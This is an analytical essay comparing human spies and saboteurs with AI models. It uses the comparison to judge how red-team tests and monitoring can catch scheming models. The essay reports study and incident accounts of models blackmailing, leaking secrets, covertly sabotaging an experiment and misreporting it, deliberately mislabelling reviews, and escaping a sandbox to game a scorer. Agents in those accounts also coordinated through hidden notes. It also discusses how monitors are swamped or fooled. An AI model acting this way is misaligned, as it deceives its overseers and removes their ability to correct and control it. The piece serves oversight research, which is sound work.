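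In 1985 and 1986 the CIA and FBI lost nearly every important source they had against the Soviet Union, so they knew something was badly wrong. In 1991 they set up a joint unit to find who could have caused the losses. Its staff found that large deposits in Ames's bank account had closely followed his meetings with a Soviet official. But the unit's report in March 1993 presented him only as one of 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. His arrest didn't explain everything. Ames and Hanssen had separately betrayed the same two KGB officers in 1985, so tracing a loss to one spy didn't rule out another.

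Ana Montes is much harder to dismiss as careless. According to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. She joined the Defense Intelligence Agency the next year and spied there for 16 years. She did it because she was angry about American policy in Central America, and she said she would have refused payment. While spying, she became the Pentagon's leading analyst on Cuba, won a national intelligence award and passed a lie-detector test.

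Montes decided early on never to take documents out of the building, and she looked up only subjects she could explain as part of her work. A routine reinvestigation in 1991 turned up a false statement on her job application, but officials let her keep her access. In 1996 a colleague reported his suspicions about her. A DIA investigator interviewed Montes and several others but could not substantiate the report.

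The FBI was also looking for an unknown Cuban agent, and at first thought the agent was probably at the CIA. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) bases its account on a book by the DIA investigator. The investigator learned of the FBI's search in 2000 and claims to have recognised Montes as the spy within fifteen minutes. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, sooner than it would have liked, because she was about to gain access to plans for the war in Afghanistan. One Pentagon official told the inquiry, "We only really catch the dumb spies", and added that in her case they had been lucky.

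A regular review of computer searches would probably have exposed Hanssen, but Montes's searches looked like part of her job because most of them were. She is the better guide to which human strategies are hardest to catch, even though Hanssen went uncaught for longer and is more famous.

In all three cases, investigators knew there was a spy well before they knew who it was. They knew in Ames's case because sources were being lost, and in the other two because of information about the Russian and Cuban services. Routine security checks exposed none of the three.

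### Sabotage and its resemblance to bad luck

The public record of insider sabotage is thinner. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases for people who run nuclear sites. The most spectacular took place in 1982 at Koeberg, a South African nuclear power plant that had not yet started operating. Rodney Wilkinson, who was working with the African National Congress, got explosives into the plant and set them off on a reactor. The attack was obviously deliberate, and Wilkinson did not intend it to look like an accident.

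A case thirty years later was much less clear. In 2012 workers at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California, found a fault that would have made a backup generator fail in an emergency. The plant was shut down at the time, so the fault caused no harm. The company's investigation found evidence of "potential tampering", and Bunn and Sagan call it apparent sabotage by an insider. They also cite an older study in which the US nuclear regulator counted 32 "possibly deliberate" damaging acts at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders.

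Uncertainty about whether an incident was sabotage is a serious problem for anyone compiling a record. If a secret document turns up in Moscow, somebody must have passed it on, but a generator can fail by itself. Investigators therefore have to establish that a crime took place before they can look for the culprit, and if they mistake sabotage for a fault, the case never enters the record.

Sabotage is especially easy to mistake for bad luck in research, because so much research fails anyway. *Sabotage!*, a 2010 article by Brendan Maher in *Nature*, describes how Vipul Bhrigu, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, spent months spoiling a graduate student's experiments. They worked in the same laboratory, so he didn't need to break in. The student at first thought she was making mistakes. When she did raise the possibility of sabotage, the police questioned her as a suspect.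 Hidden cameras caught Bhrigu in April 2010, and he admitted that he had been trying to slow her down.

The closest human precedent for sabotage by an AI agent at an AI company comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In 2024 it dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model on a research project. ByteDance said that its commercial products were unaffected and that rumours about the scale of the damage were greatly exaggerated. It later sued the intern for about $1.1 million. Even an intern apparently had enough access to disrupt work at a large AI company. The case is little help in judging how long a more senior or more patient person could have continued.

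### What the larger studies found

Famous cases are a poor guide to what is typical. Taylor and Snow (1997) asked in *Cold War Spies* why Americans had betrayed their country and how they got caught, and remarked that not much had been written about traitors as a class. Researchers have since counted cases more systematically, though mostly cases of espionage.

In the main study of sabotage, published in 2005, the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders had deliberately harmed an organization's computer systems, data or staff. They used case files and interviews. In 85% of the cases the insider had a grievance beforehand, in 84% revenge was a motive, and in 62% the insider had planned the attack.

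In these 49 cases, about 59% of the attackers had already left the organization, and fewer than half still had authorized access when they attacked. Most of the attacks were discovered because a system behaved strangely or stopped working. An employee who subtly degraded a system for years would be unlikely to appear in a sample like this, and even if one did, 49 cases would be too few to estimate how common such people are.

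The fullest figures on espionage come from PERSEREC, a research centre that the Pentagon set up after discovering that a navy radioman, John Walker, had been spying for 20 years. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analysed its database of 209 Americans, using mainly press reports, books and other public sources. Most had been convicted, but the database also includes people who died, defected or made a deal with prosecutors, as long as there was clear evidence against them. Herbig grouped them by when they started:

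| Began spying | People | Stopped before passing anything | Less than 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 6 | 14 | 23 | 25 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 29 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| All | 209 | 54 | 38 | 61 | 56 |

About a quarter of the known spies never passed on anything, and about another quarter lasted five years or more. Of the 155 who did pass something on, 36% lasted at least that long. The spies vary so much that an average over all of them describes hardly any of them. Many of the failures in the 1980s were young soldiers and sailors hoping to make some money. Others never met a real foreign buyer, such as Brian Orr, who had worked on computers for the US Air Force and sold data for $5,000 to an FBI agent posing as a representative of China.

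Camp, who works at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed nine espionage cases from between 1941 and 2011. Camp wrote the studies for a graduate course and chose the cases for their lessons, so they can't be used to estimate how common any behavior is among spies. They do show what the people around a spy saw. Clyde Conrad, for instance, looked after war plans for the US Army in Germany and sold them to Hungary. His commanders found him so useful that they let him stay overseas for more than sixteen years, despite a policy of moving soldiers every three years. He invited at least four colleagues to join an illegal money-making scheme, and none of them reported it.

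One recurring pattern across these very different sources is that insiders mostly use access they already have, which need not be high-level. In another of Camp's cases, Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador to Turkey during the Second World War, photographed thousands of secret documents that the ambassador kept at home. In Herbig's most recent group, 44% had no current security clearance when they started spying. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

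Insiders also tend to use their normal work as cover. Montes did this most thoroughly, but Conrad's job was to handle the documents he sold, and Bhrigu had a legitimate reason to be in the laboratory. Many insiders planned ahead, though not always competently. Hanssen was careful to hide his name from his Soviet handlers, but he gave them documents that could only have come from the FBI.

Grievance is common among saboteurs, but it explains spying less well. Among the people in Herbig's database who began spying after 1990, money was a motive for 28% and divided loyalties for 22%, and 68% received no payment. The inquiry into Hanssen concluded that greed, ideology and resentment did not fully explain his conduct. Part of the attraction seems to have been spying itself, which he called an "addiction".

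In the recorded cases, colleagues often noticed warning signs. The extreme example in Bunn and Sagan is Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Hasan had spent years openly defending suicide bombers to his colleagues and superiors, yet every one of his formal evaluations was positive. But insiders who gave no warning are especially likely to be missing from the record, so we can't conclude from it that insiders usually give themselves away and organizations just fail to listen.

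### The people nobody caught

Most collections of insider cases include only people who got caught. The Software Engineering Institute's collection of 3,000 incidents is limited by design to cases that ended in court. Herbig's rules for including a case are looser, but they still require clear evidence against a particular person, and Herbig says there are undoubtedly more American spies whom nobody has uncovered.

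The record could leave out many spies. Suppose a spy has a 5% chance of detection each year and never stops. The chance of still being undetected after n years is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% after 10 years and 34% after 21. If a hundred such people had started spying when Hanssen did, in 1979, about 34 would still have been unknown when the FBI arrested him 21 years later.

The spies caught so far would also give a misleading idea of how long detection takes. With a 5% chance of being caught each year, a spy lasts 1/0.05, or 20, years on average. But an analyst who studied the group after ten years would see only the 40 spies caught by then, who had lasted about five years on average, and might well conclude that spies are caught quickly.

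Something like this may affect a trend in Herbig's data. The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% in the first group to 26% in the second and 18% in the third, which Herbig calls heartening. Security may have improved, but the database could not include someone who started in 2008 and was still spying undetected in 2015, while investigators have had decades to find the people who started in the 1950s. Some of the older spies came to light only after 2008. Undetected spies are less likely to explain the drop from the first group to the second, because by 2015 investigators had also had at least 25 years to find the people in the second.

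Selection changes the mix of strategies too. Suppose there are 100 careless spies, each with a 30% chance of detection per year, and 100 careful ones with a 5% chance. After ten years, this is what the record would look like:

| | Started | Caught within 10 years | Still free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Careful | 100 | 40 | 60 |

In this example, careless spies make up half of those who started but 71% of those caught. Of the 63 who are still free, 60 are careful. A tester who copied the methods of the 137 known cases in the same proportions would therefore have a set of attacks that was too easy to catch. The example illustrates the Pentagon official's remark about dumb spies, although 40 of the 100 careful spies also end up in the record.

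All these rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To estimate the chance of detection, we would need to know how many people spied, including those who went undetected. Herbig's 209 cases are compatible with a true total of 250 or of 2,000. The chance of detection probably also changes over time. It may rise suddenly when a foreign intelligence officer defects, and it falls when a spy stops, as Hanssen did for several years at a time. If he had stopped for good in 1991, the FBI might never have found him.

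The record includes a few people whom nobody caught at the time. The British knew there was a leak but failed to trace it to Bazna, partly because the ambassador thought Bazna, his valet, was too stupid to be a spy. Fritz Kolbe, an official in the German Foreign Ministry, gave the Allies more than 2,600 secret documents between 1943 and the end of the war because he hated the Nazis. Wilkinson got away from Koeberg and later told a journalist how he had done it. These cases are valuable because detection played no part in selecting them. They suggest that an insider need not be a genius to succeed, since Bazna succeeded largely because the ambassador broke the rules about where to keep secret papers. But three cases that happened to become public can't show what the typical uncaught insider is like.

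The record is probably less complete for sabotage than for spying. A spy normally has a customer, and information can leak from the customer's side. Such leaks provided much of the information in the searches that ended with Hanssen and Montes, and payments from the customer helped expose Ames. A saboteur working alone has no handler who might defect and no unexplained income. If the damage looks like an ordinary failure, nobody may have a reason to investigate. The known saboteurs therefore tend to be people who wanted attention, broke something important or continued long enough for the victim to install cameras. The quiet sabotage that the record tends to miss is the kind that matters most for testing whether monitoring can catch a model that is leaving hidden flaws in its work.

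### Fear of prison and the limits of the record

The record also depends on what people were willing to risk. Hanssen told investigators he would never have spied if he had thought detection was very likely. He said guilt made him stop spying in 1991, but the inquiry was sceptical, noting that the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew a new hunt for spies had begun. A 30% chance of life in prison will deter nearly everyone from an act, even though a monitor would miss it 70% of the time. Such acts may be rare in the record only because few people dare to try them, and the same punishment would not necessarily deter a model.

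Coercion shapes the record as well. In 2004 thieves in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two bank managers to force the managers to help them steal £26 million from the bank. Bunn and Sagan use the case to show why background checks aren't enough. Someone coerced in this way may have no grievance, debts or history of breaking rules. The many resentful engineers and indebted officials in the record reflect people's reasons for betraying an employer, which are only loosely related to what they could do if they wanted to.

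The record can prove that certain things are possible. If Montes spied for 16 years using only what her job gave her, then a person can do that, at least against the security of the time. One reliable case is enough to prove this, even an unrepresentative one. The record therefore gives a minimum for human ability but no maximum, because better attempts may have gone unnoticed and people may have decided against others that would have worked. It's also a weak guide to how the same people would do against better monitoring than the FBI's.

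Testers don't have to stay within these limits. They can start from the known cases, give extra weight to the insiders who lasted longest, and then try things no sensible employee would risk, because testers don't face prison. The attacks they devise can therefore be harder to catch than anything in the historical record. Whether they are depends on the testers' skill and imagination, and can't be determined from the 209 known spies.

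## Whether models reuse human strategies or find their own

Testers who invent attacks draw on their own imagination and on what they know about other people. A model can learn strategies from the human writing that developers first train it on. It can also find strategies later in training through trial and reward, and these may include methods that no person ever wrote down. Tests made by people should cover the strategies learned from text fairly well, but there is no particular reason to expect them to cover those found through trial and reward.

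### Imitation and search

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. To do this well, the model has to learn how people behave as well as grammar. The text probably includes news reports about Hanssen and Ames, spy novels, security manuals and many stories about computers that turn on their makers. A model trained on this text can continue a story about a resentful employee the way such stories usually go, and if it is working as an agent, it continues the story by taking actions.

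Reinforcement learning comes later. The developer has the model attempt a task many times, and a program or another model scores the results. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. Nobody has to demonstrate a good method, and a scorer that checks only results will reward a bad method as much as a good one if the results are the same.

Suppose a model tries a shortcut in one attempt out of 1,000, and each round of training doubles the odds that it does so. The odds start at 1 to 999. After ten rounds they are 1,024 to 999, so the model uses the shortcut about half the time. If the model had never tried the shortcut, training could not have rewarded it. Trial-and-error training therefore tends to start from behavior the model learned by imitation and move away from it as successes add up.

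AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to some commentators, and AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo played it because its search showed that the move was strong, and it won the game.

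In 2019 OpenAI trained simple agents to play hide-and-seek in a virtual world with movable boxes and ramps, without showing them any human games. Over hundreds of millions of rounds, the hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. The seekers then learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not known the simulation allowed.

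Both programs found methods that the people who built them had not thought of, so search can produce new strategies. But the programs could practise endlessly against exact rules, and nobody trains a model on millions of rounds of office sabotage, so these cases don't show that a model would be inventive at it.

### Blackmail and leaks in simulated companies

The blackmail case that Summerfield and colleagues criticized belongs to a larger study of agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent deliberately acts against its operator's instructions or interests in pursuit of a goal. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies and ran each test 100 times. In the main blackmail test, the model had instructions to serve American interests, then received news that the company was dropping that aim and would replace the model the same day. Claude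 Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, and GPT-4o in 15%.

In another test, a supposed rival asked the model for a defence contractor's secret blueprints. Nobody threatened to replace it, but the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. Every model leaked the blueprints in at least some runs, from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others.

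Blackmail and leaking are old crimes, and the models that departed from the expected scenario stayed close to it. One version of Claude told the executive's wife about his affair in a message disguised as an automated security alert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company.

The triggers also resembled those of human insiders, such as being about to lose a job or thinking that the organization has betrayed its purpose. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was one by Llama 4 Maverick. The particular goal mattered too. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, each in conflict with the company's, and the share of runs with a leak ranged from 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was individual autonomy. The model had the same access every time, so most of the difference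 came from the role the prompt gave it.

### The explanation from fiction

Anthropic's later explanation, which Graves mentions, was that the model had reproduced a plot from its training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded this kind of misconduct, but concluded that this training had mostly failed to override what the model learned from text. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of chats without tool use, which gave little guidance to an agent with an email account.

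Researchers tested whether models were following a plot borrowed from existing stories, partly by changing the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI was not called Claude. The researchers also trained a model on new stories about AIs that behave well. Its misconduct fell significantly, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail or similar temptations. With a larger collection that included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%.

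This is good evidence that what a model reads affects what it does as an agent. It is weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because uplifting stories might reduce blackmail whatever its cause. A more direct test would be to retrain the model from scratch without the science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues call science fiction only the most likely source. They didn't examine the influence of real spy cases, so it remains unclear whether a model that betrays its company is influenced more by accounts of spies like Hanssen or by fiction.

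Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has gone through the blackmail test without blackmailing anyone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero rate is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems, because Anthropic had trained the model on similar scenarios, and in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%.

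A red team that copied its attacks from the 2025 study would now be testing for behavior that current Claude models rarely show. The retraining that reduced this behavior may not have affected other strategies.

### Quiet sabotage in 2026

A follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), found some of those others using an automated auditor, an AI that played the model's colleagues and simulated the company's computer systems. The researchers read the transcripts and picked out the most revealing. To estimate how often each kind of misconduct occurred, they ran the same scenario 20 times with each model and had another model, GPT-5.5, judge the transcripts.

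One scenario, run with 12 models, takes place at an AI company. The agent is helping a research team that is about to alter a model. The agent has objected because it thinks the change will leave the model unable to say that it withdraws its consent. The project's leader has heard the objection twice, restricted the agent's right to post messages, and declared the matter closed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly in 200 runs. However, eight of them did openly override the team, each in 5 to 13 of its 20 runs, for example by putting the work on hold without permission.

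Twenty runs are too few to measure a rate precisely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of covert sabotage is about 34% to 74%. For a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs, the exact formula used earlier for clean tests gives an upper limit of about 14%.

In the case that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment, the team would notice and restart it. So it secretly made the planned change ineffective, let the work finish, and reported that everything had gone well, without mentioning what it had done. When the leader asked specifically whether the team had got the experiment it approved, the agent admitted that it had not, and said her questions had "left me no room to lie by omission".

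Apart from the unusual grievance, a person could have done all of this. Bhrigu's sabotage in Michigan followed much the same course, and grievances were common among the known human saboteurs too.

The confession was not typical of Gemini, though. Lynch and colleagues describe other cases in which it lied when people questioned it. In one, a colleague caught the agent after it had invented results and altered records. The agent then reasoned that a dramatic confession would stop the project by setting off a long investigation. Most human saboteurs would not try this because they would fear prison.

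In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 ended up acting more like a spy's handler. It was working at a fictional version of Anthropic and believed that the company had published a false safety claim. It tried to email outside reviewers, but the system blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee, repeatedly told her that she didn't have to act, and helped her word a harmless-looking question for researchers at other companies.

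The human parallel is weaker for what Lynch and colleagues call motivated mislabelling. They asked models to judge whether another model had obeyed its operator in each of 18 transcripts. The other model had refused on ethical grounds every time, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when told that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, but only 3% of the time when told that the consequence was reversed.

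A teacher who raises a mark to protect a pupil also falsifies a record for a good cause. But the judge believed, roughly, that its labels would determine what the next generation of models valued, and a teacher's marks don't have that effect on future teachers. The judge therefore used an old method for a reason that a human insider could hardly have. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about causes that Claude models tend to care about.

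### The influence of the people who wrote the scenarios

People wrote all these scenarios and revised them until they found something striking. If a prompt tells a model about an affair, sets a deadline and provides an email account, its writer has already largely devised the blackmail. The models' strategies may therefore resemble human ones because of how the experimenters designed the scenarios.

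Anthropic concedes much of this. For the 2025 study, it repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make misconduct by two of its own models more likely, and it closed off the honest alternatives. It also says the model may have used the affair simply because the prompt mentioned it, a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect. Lynch and colleagues developed their sabotage scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which then did worst in it, and they warn against using the results to rank models.

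The way researchers identify misconduct may add to the effect. People reading transcripts will most easily notice wrongs they already have a name for, such as fraud or blackmail, and the judging model could only sort runs into categories people had defined. An agent that did something harmful with no human counterpart might have just looked confused.

Models may also act out what they think testers want to see. Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It committed covert sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so its suspicion made little visible difference, though the numbers are tiny. In Anthropic's 2025 study, which had a larger sample, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said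 it was a test. If its stated beliefs were its real ones, this is the opposite of what one would expect from a model performing for testers.

The objection doesn't explain why models in the same scenario behaved so differently. All 12 had the same grievance and opportunity, yet ten never covertly sabotaged the experiment. The researchers largely determined which kinds of misconduct were possible, but not whether a model would take part. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that some models will use a human strategy if the situation suggests one, though they are poor evidence about which strategies a model would choose in a situation nobody had arranged.

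### An attack on a volunteer

Two incidents from 2026 happened without any such arrangement. In the smaller one, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then researched the maintainer and published a long personal attack on him, apparently to shame him into accepting the code. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints his account.

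The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, a claim nobody can check. The maintainer puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that its owner directed it at 20%, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5%.

If the agent did act alone, it behaved like a human author who attacks a critic after being rejected. Nobody had designed the situation to produce an attack, but somebody had given the agent a character. The file describing its personality called it a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be unpleasant to people. The agent may have written some of the file itself, since its instructions allowed it to. The case fits the idea of the model as an actor playing a part about as well as any laboratory result does. It doesn't help much in judging monitoring,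 because the agent published its attack publicly under its own name.

### Shortcuts that nobody wrote down

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, looks much more like the product of search. OpenAI was testing several models on 898 hacking exercises in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was their attempt to cheat by looking for the answers. Of the exercises the agents discussed with each other, 93% were among the 198 that no model had ever solved.

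METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the attack independently. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 700 agents joined it. The reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

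Hanssen and Montes either had motives for spying when they were hired or developed them on the job. An assignment was enough to keep these AI agents going for days. Most of them had already got the right answer by cheating. They continued the break-in because they misunderstood the scoring and thought the answer alone would not count, but continuing could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run and found that looking for ways around a task had become more common as training went on. Its technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it. The scorer gave it a high mark, and training reinforced the behaviour. Another agent had to give a message on a website a particular time, but the site had no way to set one, so the agent took control of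 the computer it was using and changed the time directly.

Students and hackers have long stolen answers, so that strategy is not new. A human precedent for the agents' cooperation is harder to find. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they began leaving notes for each other in a shared system. Human spies also leave messages in hiding places, but they have usually agreed on the place with someone beforehand. In this case, an agent left a request in case another agent found it.

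OpenAI thinks this cooperation began when it deliberately let agents work together in training, and that rewards then strengthened it where it was not allowed. By July, agents were recruiting other agents to end their own test runs early, just to collect information about the scorer for the rest. A human employee would seldom give up a job to help strangers cheat. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

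Strategies learned this way may also be harder to catch than their novelty alone would suggest. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the shortcuts it has noticed, so the ones that still earn rewards are more likely to be those its scorers and staff miss. Similarly, spies who are still free after ten years are mostly the careful ones. If a company's monitor misses the same behavior as the scorer used in training, the model may already have had a lot of practice at that behavior.

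In this case, however, the agents wrote freely about what they were doing. OpenAI was not running its monitor of written reasoning on these tests, but it later estimated that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, the bound could have held even though no tester had thought of the strategy. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, which made the behaviour easier to catch than it would have been the first time. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the shared notes, yet the leaders who handled the security problems in early July still didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

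## Where models can do more than a human insider and where they can do less

An insider's chance of escaping notice depends on circumstances as well as strategy. An employee can plan a theft at home for a month, which an agent can't do, but an agent can hide one harmful step among more actions than anyone will read. Redwood Research lists seven differences of this kind between spies and scheming models, roughly in order of importance:

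| Difference | Who is harder to catch as a result |
|---|---|
| Copies of a model may all share a goal | Model |
| Employees have private time and outside contacts | Spy |
| A company can stage repeated tests for a model and erase its memory afterwards | Spy |
| Catching one copy of a model reveals more about the others than catching one spy does | Spy |
| Models take far more actions | Model |
| People can act in the physical world | Spy |
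| Models may have superhuman abilities that nobody has found | Model |

Four of the seven differences give the spy the advantage, but Redwood Research still considers scheming models the more serious concern if they are present. Redwood drew up the list by reasoning in 2025, and most of the items now have some evidence bearing on them.

### Copies that may share a goal

When a company asks one employee to check another's work, it assumes that the two are unlikely to be in the same plot. If one employee in ten were a spy, the chance that three randomly chosen reviewers were all spies would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But if there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and all copies are scheming if one is, then the chance that three copies are all scheming is still 10%, as it would be for three hundred.

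Real copies differ more than this. In AISI's cybersecurity challenge, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Some of OpenAI's agents also refused to join the break-in at Hugging Face. So a copy that starts something harmful won't necessarily get help from the next one.

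The mislabelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues is more worrying, because it tested models as reviewers. Claude Opus 4.8 protected another model's refusals by giving the wrong label 74% of the time, without any communication with that model. Suppose a company tried to fix the problem by taking a majority vote of three copies, each wrong 74% of the time and independent of the others. The chance of a wrong majority would be

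3 × 0.74² × 0.26 + 0.74³ ≈ 83%.

The model was wrong in 74% of its reviews, so a majority vote of three independent copies would be wrong 83% of the time, and a vote of five 89%. Voting raises the error rate when each voter is wrong more than half the time. In practice, copies reading the same transcript would often make the same mistake, so a majority of three would probably be wrong between 74% and 83% of the time. When the supposed consequence was reversed, the model was wrong only 3% of the time, and a vote of three would cut that to about 0.3%. Extra copies are therefore a good check on accidental errors but a bad one on errors that the model prefers to make. The model may not have such a preference when it reviews subjects that matter less to it.

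Shared goals can also expose a scheming model. An organisation that catches one spy may still miss others, as the FBI missed Hanssen when it arrested Ames. But a company that catches one copy of a model learns something about every copy, and it can put the model in the same situation again, which the FBI could not do with Hanssen. If a model misbehaves in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, twenty repeats have about a 99% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. However, somebody has to recognise the first case as misbehaviour and tell the people in charge, which did not happen at OpenAI when one of its teams saw an agent using the shared notes.

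### More work than anyone can read

According to Redwood Research, a model could exploit the number of actions it takes by hiding a few very harmful ones among the rest, or by spreading the harm over many small failures. A human saboteur can do both, but only with the actions one person has time to take in a career. Models already do a large part of the work at some companies. Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, according to a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

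*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access after discovering that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan looked for things like web addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At one transcript a minute, a person working full time would need more than 4,000 years to read the whole collection and about 80 to read the flagged part.

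Only a model could read that many transcripts, but the reviewer in this case was Claude, which may have shared the goals of the models it was checking. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious, which is good news if Claude reviewed the transcripts honestly. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access, so an incident from January 2026 stayed unknown until August.

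A large volume of work can also raise the miss rate through false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. An employee who takes 200 actions a day causes about one false alarm per working week. If a company's agents take a million actions a day, they cause a thousand false alarms a day, and staff have to find any real attack among them. The company may then reduce the load by making the monitor less sensitive, so that it misses more attacks. Running a hundred test attacks in a copy of the system with little other activity would not reveal this increase in misses.

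Speed adds to the difficulty. Anthropic describes an attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved at the time. In the first session, the model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In the second, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of programs and refereed each other's work, and the project produced a new mathematical result. The employee in charge mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The work was honest, but if it had been sabotage, a company that read its logs once a day would not have looked until the job was about two-thirds done.

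Acting often is also risky for a scheming model. Even if a monitor misses 90% of attempts, the chance that it misses all of fifty independent attempts is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Repeated attempts therefore help a model mainly when each one looks like an ordinary mistake, or when a single success does irreversible damage.

### No private life and few outside contacts

Employees can think about a crime at home, where their employer can't watch them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) provides the best evidence of how much this helps. One of METR's researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a model to test the company's monitoring, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It concluded that current models would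 find it very hard to do the same.

In this case, a human attack was probably harder to catch than anything the model could have done, because the human could plan in private. Defenders keep this advantage over models only as long as models have to plan where a monitor can see. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening.

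Spies can also get help and prepare outside the company. They can meet their handlers, experiment with weaker AI models on their own computers, or develop malicious software. Spies in separate departments can share what they know, whereas a company can in principle stop copies of a model from communicating. But a spy who needs a handler has to communicate with one, and investigators can exploit that.

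A model can find outside contacts too if the company gives it internet access. The agent in AISI's challenge pressured a real software maintainer, and OpenAI's agents found each other through shared notes. A model's isolation therefore depends on how well the company has built and checked its systems, and an unnoticed mistake can end that isolation.

Controlling what a model knows can deprive it of useful information, but it can also remove a reason for restraint. Redwood Research points out that a developer can withhold useful facts from a model or give it false ones. In all four of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been given false information by accident. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the set-up had connected it to the open internet. A spy who breaks into a real company knows it is real, but a model that has often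 worked in simulations may sincerely believe it is attacking a fictional one.

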